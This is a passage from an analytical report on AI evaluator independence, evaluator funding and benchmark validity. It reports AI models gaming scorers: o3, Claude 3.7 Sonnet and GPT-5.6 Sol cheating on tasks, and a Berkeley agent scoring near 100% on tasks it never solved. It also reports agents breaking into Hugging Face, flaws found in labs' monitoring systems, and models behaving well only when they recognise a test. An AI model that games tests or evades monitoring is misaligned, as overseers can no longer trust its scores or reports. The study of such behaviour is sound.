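Many reports nevertheless set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. ARC Prize had labelled both scores properly, but it couldn't control which one people repeated. Its president, Greg Kamradt, also praised Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement. He may have been right, but an administrator looks less neutral when its president appears in a developer's advertising.

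Even so, readers had the less flattering score from the same administrator and for the same model. For o3 on FrontierMath, they waited four months for an independent score, which was for a different version of the model.

### What the administrators could do

| Administrator | Power to inspect | Power to exclude | Correction of the record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC (Intel) | Reviews disclosed settings; members can demand raw files | Can refuse to publish results | Added notes but kept the scores | One to two years for most results |
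| TPC (Nvidia) | Certified auditors, but only for official results | Can reject results and fine companies | Accused Nvidia publicly | About seven months |
| ImageNet (Baidu) | Could see every submission, but not who was behind each account | Asked Baidu to stay away for a year | Declared the results not directly comparable | Over five months to notice, then five days to a public notice |
| MLPerf | Competitors see code and logs; some audits | Can reject results before publication | Corrects or removes results during review | Usually a few weeks |
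| AILuminate | Controls the hidden prompts and the scoring | Can refuse a grade | No known case | No known case |
| ARC Prize | Runs the test and keeps the logs | Can bar a developer permanently | Can remove scores and announce why | No known case |

The power to exclude results has mattered less than the table might suggest. SPEC and ImageNet could both refuse future results, but that did not help people who had already relied on the old ones. Earlier inspection would have helped them more. MLPerf's reviewers have the advantage of seeing the code before publication, though the Intel case shows that they could still miss a trick hidden in a compiler.

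On paper, ARC Prize has the most direct control, since it runs the models and keeps a record of every move. In its policy, it promises to investigate and explain publicly if a developer manipulates a result. As far as is publicly known, it has never had to do this. Investigating a developer that was also a donor would be a hard test of its independence.

Corrections also need to reach readers. SPEC puts its notes on the individual results, where a careful buyer will find them, but a buyer who copied the scores into a spreadsheet in 2022 would not see them. ImageNet's organisers did not email any company's customers either, though the press coverage of Baidu probably informed them. An AI administrator could reduce this problem by giving each score a permanent page and asking anyone who quotes the score to link to it.

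### The breaches nobody found

These cases are known only because someone detected them, so they can't show how common cheating is. Suppose one test has 100 breaches and its administrator detects 1% of them, while another has two breaches and its administrator detects half. Each test will have one public scandal, although the first had 50 times as many breaches as the second. A test with no scandals may have had no breaches, or nobody may have checked for them.

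Random audits can give a better estimate. If 5% of results broke the rules, the chance of finding no breach among 60 randomly chosen results would be about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰), so 60 clean audits would be good evidence that the true rate was below about 5%. Ten clean audits would still be compatible with a rate of about 26%. MLPerf's single random audit per round is a sensible deterrent, but it would take decades to produce a precise estimate.

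This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every breach they examine. That assumption is generous, because SPEC's reviewers had examined more than 2,600 results without stopping the Intel optimisation. If auditors recognise only half the breaches, 60 clean audits rule out only breach rates above about 10%.

Breaches are also more likely to become known when they leave evidence that outsiders can examine. Baidu's submissions were in the server's logs, Intel's compiler was a product that others could examine, and Nvidia had announced its own result. If a developer trains a closed model on leaked test items, the evidence stays inside the company, and none of these administrators has the power to inspect it.

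## Can an evaluator be independent if developers control its money and access?

Evaluators working inside a developer could look for signs that it trained a model on leaked test items, but they need the developer's permission, and the developer may also pay them. The best evidence on how this dependence affects findings comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and then checked the auditors' readings.

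### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, required its teams to renew their certification every two years, and let the regulator disqualify firms that filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped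 some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four features:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
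3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of these plants, without warning the auditors, to compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

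Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. The new system cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have attracted attention.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditors reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system. The new system evidently made auditors report more honestly by changing who hired them and who checked their work, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors.

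About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants improved most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The plants in the new system got the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, back-checks do little, because auditors known for leniency win customers. If nobody repeats the readings, a well-paid auditor can keep the fee, skip the work and also take a bribe. Random assignment also fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

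The bonus came a year later, and non-experimental evidence suggests it made the readings more accurate. But it was probably too small to keep auditors honest on its own. The researchers estimate that proper measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than measuring nothing, while the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 more than the least accurate. An auditor who cared only about that year's income could still have gained by inventing the figures. Many were presumably also deterred by the fear of losing their certification or their place in the scheme.

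### What carries over to AI

AI developers are in much the same position as the factories under the old system. They choose their evaluators, sometimes pay them, and don't have to invite them back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside assessment "where appropriate," which leaves each company plenty of discretion.

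A fixed fee does not remove the pressure to be lenient. Suppose an evaluator can expect four more $500,000 contracts from a satisfied developer, and a harsh report would halve the chance of getting each one. The harsh report would then cost the evaluator $1 million in expected income. If someone else assigned and paid the evaluator, as in Gujarat, it would lose much less by displeasing the developer.

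Random assignment would be harder to arrange in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms, whereas only a few companies train the most capable models and few organisations can assess them. An evaluator that loses one developer's goodwill loses access to a large share of those models. A developer could also build friendly relations with every evaluator it might be assigned.

Back-checks should transfer well to AI benchmarks, because a second evaluator can rerun a random 20% of the items on the same model with the same harness. Paying for accuracy is harder, because a pollution reading can be compared with another reading, but a judgement about whether a company's safeguards would catch a deceptive model has no such reference. Paying evaluators more for agreeing with one another would give them a reason to copy, which PeerBench's reviewers already have.

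Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant for failing to submit an audit, or punish it for bad results. Even so, roughly three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that. An honest AI evaluation may have less effect if the developer can refuse to take part or ignore the findings. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

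### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, has written AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. The Forum's members include METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the first version of AEF-1 to 4 December 2025.

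Adan and colleagues summarise the conditions on access. The evaluator must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally can also study the model's inner workings. It needs enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests. It must also control its scope, its methods and how it presents the results, and the methods must be transparent.

The independence conditions bar the developer from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator but, as worded, do not rule out an ordinary fee from the developer. The evaluator must also disclose relevant conflicts of interest, using a checklist.

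AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists three early users of the AEF-1 standard. Transluce used it for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR for a May 2026 report on frontier risks, and the biosecurity group SecureBio for its principles. People from all three organisations are among the standard's authors, so their use of it is weak evidence of wider acceptance.

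Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 also assumes an evaluator already has access to a model. An organisation that never gets access from a developer does not appear in any checklist. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, groups that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing, funding or models were at most partially independent.

### Personal and financial ties

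In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned in November whether the Forum's members are independent. He traced how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that fund evaluators, and how staff move between all three. The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks many people would, and asks how they would feel if oil companies had similar ties to their evaluators.

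His objection is to the structure and does not depend on anyone's intentions. It is a good reason to disclose these ties, but it does not show that the ties biased a particular report. Depending on donors could also push evaluators in the other direction, toward finding danger, because some of the charities were set up to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In December, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) listed what he saw as loopholes in it.

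The checklist's clearest gap concerns recent jobs and job offers. Its question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman found a real example in METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. One evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic, but the answer to the employment question was "No". His source is the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR seems to have revealed the talks voluntarily. In another case, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR worked on a report covering OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not show his previous job.

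AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover both cases, but it relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts. A direct question about the past four years would be easy to add and harder to overlook.

His point about competitors' stakes also fits the text. The clause on control mentions only the developer under test, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaching the clause, though AEF-1 does require disclosure of a competitor's shareholding. This matters for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

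American heart specialists have a stricter rule for people who write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could let someone with shares in a rival explain a technical point but give that person no part in the conclusions.

**Donors' holdings** are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The clauses he quotes support this reading, since they cover only the developer's control and the evaluator's staff. A donor with shares in a developer could lose money from a harsh report and then cut the evaluator's grant. Evaluators could ask their largest donors to declare such holdings, though some donors might give elsewhere.

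He is also right that AEF-1 does little about future access, but no disclosure rule could do much. Almost everyone who evaluates closed models hopes to get access again, so readers would learn nothing about a particular report from a disclosure of that hope. Evaluators need either a contract that guarantees access for several years whatever they find, or someone other than the developer to decide who gets access again.

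### What embedded evaluators were promised

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to staff, documents and internal systems. Nuclear plants, banks and food factories already have inspectors on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR carried out the first such assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

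METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The two non-profits also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal what it had removed. Readers therefore could not judge whether anything important was missing.

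In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter on the conditions that would make such evaluations credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run organisations that could be hired to carry out these evaluations.

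The letter calls for:

- evaluators that frontier AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment tied to their findings;
- several evaluators with different expertise, who can publicly disagree;
- publication of findings and evidence, after a time-limited check for sensitive information, and direct contact with the company's board;
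- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report;
- the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

The letter does not forbid developers from paying evaluators. The continued funding it demands would reduce the pressure that remains under a fixed fee, but the letter does not explicitly guarantee that an evaluator can return.

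Charnock and colleagues go further on some points. They want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. A developer that refuses a request for information should give the evaluator its reasons. Developers should be able to remove only sensitive material from the reports, and the evaluator should tell readers whether the missing parts affect the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems should go to the company's board or another oversight body.

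Developers reasonably worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators on site and requiring cooling-off periods before they can take certain jobs. Extending these periods to jobs at the developer under assessment would address Bak-Coleman's objection about job offers.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements to the voluntary White House accord it had signed in September. The newsletter thezvi reproduces many of the terms.

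| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before publishing what staff say |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Covers one run; the scope of a broader review of monitoring is not settled |
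| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results, safety documents and researchers | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", which the announcement does not define | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

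Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has the most detailed published terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer review, when METR and Redwood could not even disclose that removals had been made.

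The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. If an employee tells Apollo that engineers often switch off a safeguard, for example, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that, so readers at least know there is a gap. But OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), so Apollo may not get the records it needs as proof.

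OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If someone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule may well discourage employees from reporting problems. IOSCO, by contrast, expects administrators of financial benchmarks to provide a channel for whistleblowers.

### Do the agreements keep the promise?

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of an assessor's team.

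Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. According to thezvi, OpenAI attributed the dismissals to improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with assessors.

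The newsletter also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower. Evaluators who choose their own methods can still miss a serious problem if the developer decides which part of its work they examine.

Goodfire looks more like a contractor, since it will help OpenAI find faults and improve its models. The newsletter cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be valuable, but it is an awkward choice as an independent assessor because OpenAI reportedly tried to buy it and a rival has invested in it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned in September that badly designed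 outside assessments could protect AI companies more than people.

OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR, published by Boise State Public Radio, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

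The agreements, which no law required OpenAI to accept, give outsiders much more access than they had before. If Apollo's six people work full time, their four months add up to 24 person-months, more than thirty times the work in METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run it studies.

Even so, the agreements don't give evaluators the same access as employees. An OpenAI researcher can read internal messages and talk to colleagues who aren't on an approved list. The agreements make sense as pilots, but in its announcement OpenAI neither mentioned Altman's pledge nor set a date for meeting it.

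Anthropic pledged an ongoing arrangement. METR's March pilot came before that pledge, and METR's November report covered only the effect of AI on the speed of Anthropic's research. These two separate assessments are useful outside checks, but they do not provide evaluators who stay and can follow a problem from one model to the next.

### Who should pay?

Many evaluators are small enough to depend on a few AI companies for their income. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare this dependence with that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. They say Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Evaluators who used to work for an AI company may also still own shares in it that they cannot yet sell.

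Developer contracts are the simplest way to pay for an evaluation, but they give the developer the most power, because it can end the evaluator's income and access with one decision. Free computing credits are only slightly better, since the company that provides them can usually take them back.

**Philanthropic grants** avoid this dependence for a while. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period because an AI company cannot withdraw it. But that period may be short. One Open Philanthropy call for proposals offered between $200,000 and $5 million for six months to two years. At retail prices, ARC Prize's twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra would have cost more than the smallest of these grants.

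**A pooled industry fund** most resembles the payment system in Gujarat. An older precedent comes from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV. Boiler owners shared a strong interest in preventing explosions, and an association that insured boilers would have lost money by passing dangerous ones.

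But the Gujarat experiment did not test an industry fund, because the researchers raised the money themselves and the plants had no say in how it was spent. If AI companies ran a fund together, they could choose lenient evaluators or cut the budget after several bad reports. To prevent this, a separate body would have to assign the evaluators, and the companies would have to commit their contributions in advance.

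**Public money** frees evaluators from both companies and donors. Government institutes in the United States and Britain already test OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. A government institute can therefore find serious faults that a developer later makes public. But a government that wants its own AI companies to succeed could pressure the institute or cut its budget, and a developer can leave a voluntary agreement.

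| Source of money | Who could withhold it after an unwelcome result | Who could withhold access | What would weaken this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer contract | The developer | The developer | A long contract with payment in advance |
| Philanthropy | The donor or foundation | The developer | Longer grants from several donors |
| Pooled industry fund | The contributing companies, or whoever runs the fund | The developer | Fixed contributions and a separate body that assigns evaluators |
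| Public money | The government or legislature | The developer, if the agreement is voluntary | A budget fixed for several years and a right of access |

The developer still controls access, whichever of these sources funds the evaluator. A well-funded evaluator can test public models and criticise what it finds, but it needs the developer's permission to inspect training data or unreleased models. To match the Gujarat reform, AI evaluation would need outside payment, evaluators whom the developer did not choose, and second teams that repeat some of the work.

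Developers could agree to test such a system by randomly assigning evaluators for some model releases and choosing their own for others. A second team would repeat the tests, and researchers could compare the errors in the two groups. If the difference were as large as in Gujarat, where false reports fell from 29% to 6%, about 42 evaluations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial of that size would probably need several developers, and several tests of the same model would provide less evidence than the same number of tests on different models.

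## What can independence not fix?

Independence cannot fix a test that lacks validity, the degree to which a score measures what its administrator claims it measures. An honest administrator can publish a misleading score if the marking is wrong, or if the test covers only a small part of the skill it is named after. In the Gujarat experiment, a second team could expose a false pollution reading by measuring again, but a second team that repeats a faulty AI test will get the same wrong score, however independent both teams are.

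### Correct repairs that failed

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real bug reports in 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed. Its fix must pass tests it cannot see, including tests the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping the ones that seemed sound.

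The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

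In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the bug report did not mention. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work beyond what the bug report described. One report described one fault in a mathematics function, but the tests also checked repairs to two others.

The Decoder mistakenly reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and such problems are more likely to be faulty than a random sample. It found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. A model that solved everything except those 82 problems would score 83.6%, so the leading models may have had little room left to improve by honest means.

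An earlier outside review for Epoch AI found fewer faults. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) put the error rate at 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain identified 85 problems that none of the top five systems had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. The difference from OpenAI's 59.4% is too large to be chance alone, but the two reviews chose their problems differently and OpenAI had more reviewers. In both reviews, many of the hardest problems were faulty. Those problems matter most for comparing leading models, because those models all solve the easy ones.

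### Poor repairs that passed

Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written repairs for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests.

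The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of the original human repairs, even though the projects had accepted all of them at the time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after a similar adjustment for the automated tests, which every human repair passes, scores from the tests were about 24 points higher than scores from the maintainers. Some of the rejected repairs were merely untidy, but others did not fix the bug or broke other code.

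The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a rejected fix. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since.

METR found little sign of the fault that OpenAI reported. It also showed the maintainers 31 repairs that had failed the tests, and they considered the tests wrong on only one of the 27 problems involved. But the sample was small, and a repair can be bad even when the test is faulty.

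Overly strict tests lower a model's score and overly lenient ones raise it. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell from the score alone. Even with perfect marking, the benchmark would cover a narrow range of work. According to Brand and Denain, an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small bugs in well-known Python code, but much weaker evidence that it can design a large new system.

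### The replacement had similar faults

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. Later that year it audited the 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

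Neither group closely examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the real share could be higher. The faults included overly strict tests, vague or misleading instructions, and tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the best score must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests may explain some of those points, and models may have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized it in training. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

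### Can a tested developer audit its own test?

OpenAI published both audits even though its models compete on these benchmarks. It was well placed to find the faults because it had resources that few outside administrators can match. If each of o3's 64 runs covered all 500 problems, OpenAI had about 32,000 attempts to examine, and it could afford several engineers per problem.

OpenAI also had an interest in the result. The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of rivals, especially open models, so discrediting it may help a leading developer. But OpenAI's evidence of contamination included its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that contained the detail missing from the task. OpenAI also had to admit that its advice to switch to SWE-bench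 Pro had been wrong. These admissions make its findings more credible, and outsiders can check its examples because the problems are public.

The choice of which problems to audit is a subtler source of bias. OpenAI started with problems that its own model, o3, had failed, so it was likely to find faults that had lowered o3's score. It was less likely to find faults that had lowered only its rivals' scores, or lenient tests that had raised o3's. METR found many lenient tests by examining repairs that had passed. An independent administrator could avoid this bias by auditing a random sample of all problems. If 30% of problems were faulty, a sample of 100 would estimate that rate to within about nine percentage points.

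### How Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath

FrontierMath also had many errors, although expert mathematicians had written and checked its problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were correct and promised new scores after human review. On 12 June it released a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

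| Part of FrontierMath | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The counts of corrections and removals come from the change record in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose after the update but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. One would expect this if most errors had made correct answers look wrong for every model. The old scores would have served a buyer comparing two models nearly as well, but anyone using them to judge how much advanced mathematics AI could do would have underestimated it.

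The repair came 19 months after Epoch AI announced the benchmark. Secrecy probably contributed to the delay, since most outsiders could not check the problems for mistakes. The problems in SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, are public, so three organisations could publish separate studies of them.

Epoch AI handled the errors well once it had found them. It warned readers before the corrections were ready, published the number of changes, kept the old version available and retested some earlier models. Its page on the coding benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labelled "Flawed", lists changes to the harness by date and explains why Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems. But the page still quotes the old error estimate of 5% to 10% without mentioning OpenAI's higher figure, so readers can't tell how flawed Epoch AI now thinks the benchmark is.

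### High scores without solving anything

A benchmark with perfect questions can still have a scorer that models can exploit. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports on work led by Hao Wang, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. His team built an agent to exploit weaknesses in how eight well-known benchmarks run and score AI agents. The agent solved none of the tasks but scored about 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

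The researchers set out to break these benchmarks, so their result does not show that any developer's published score was false. But some models exploit scorers without being built to do so. Buntz cites METR's 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet manipulated the scoring of some tasks. On certain tasks where the model could see the scoring program, it did this in every attempt.

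An independent administrator running one of the eight benchmarks could have published a perfect score in good faith, and rules on funding or conflicts of interest would not have prevented it. The administrator would have needed people to attack the scorer before release and to read a sample of what the models did. Wang's team has developed a program that scans benchmarks for such weaknesses.

### One model, three results

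An administrator that catches a model cheating still has to decide what to do with the score. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's "50% time horizon". A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours.

Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. METR (2026) detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts.

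| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is below 20 hours. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 50% (three out of six) and the horizon is exactly 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours.

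Each rule has a reasonable defence. A model that cheated has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure avoids overstating its skill. But the model might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible, and someone worried about dangerous abilities may not want to assume that it would have failed. Leaving out the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

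The choice also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

METR published all three results but considered none of them robust. Because its own test had failed, it had to depend more on OpenAI's numbers. It used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, placed Sol below even the lower "High" threshold.

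OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions. Still, it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR would have had the same difficulty with the scores even if it had been fully independent. Administrators can at least publish their rule on cheating before they test a model, so that nobody can choose the rule after seeing which result looks better.

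### Models that recognise a test

Many safety benchmarks have a further weakness because they measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model that recognises a safety test may be able to pass by behaving well until the test is over, whereas on a mathematics exam it would still have to solve the problems.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate of misconduct is:

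measured rate = 10% × (1 − r)

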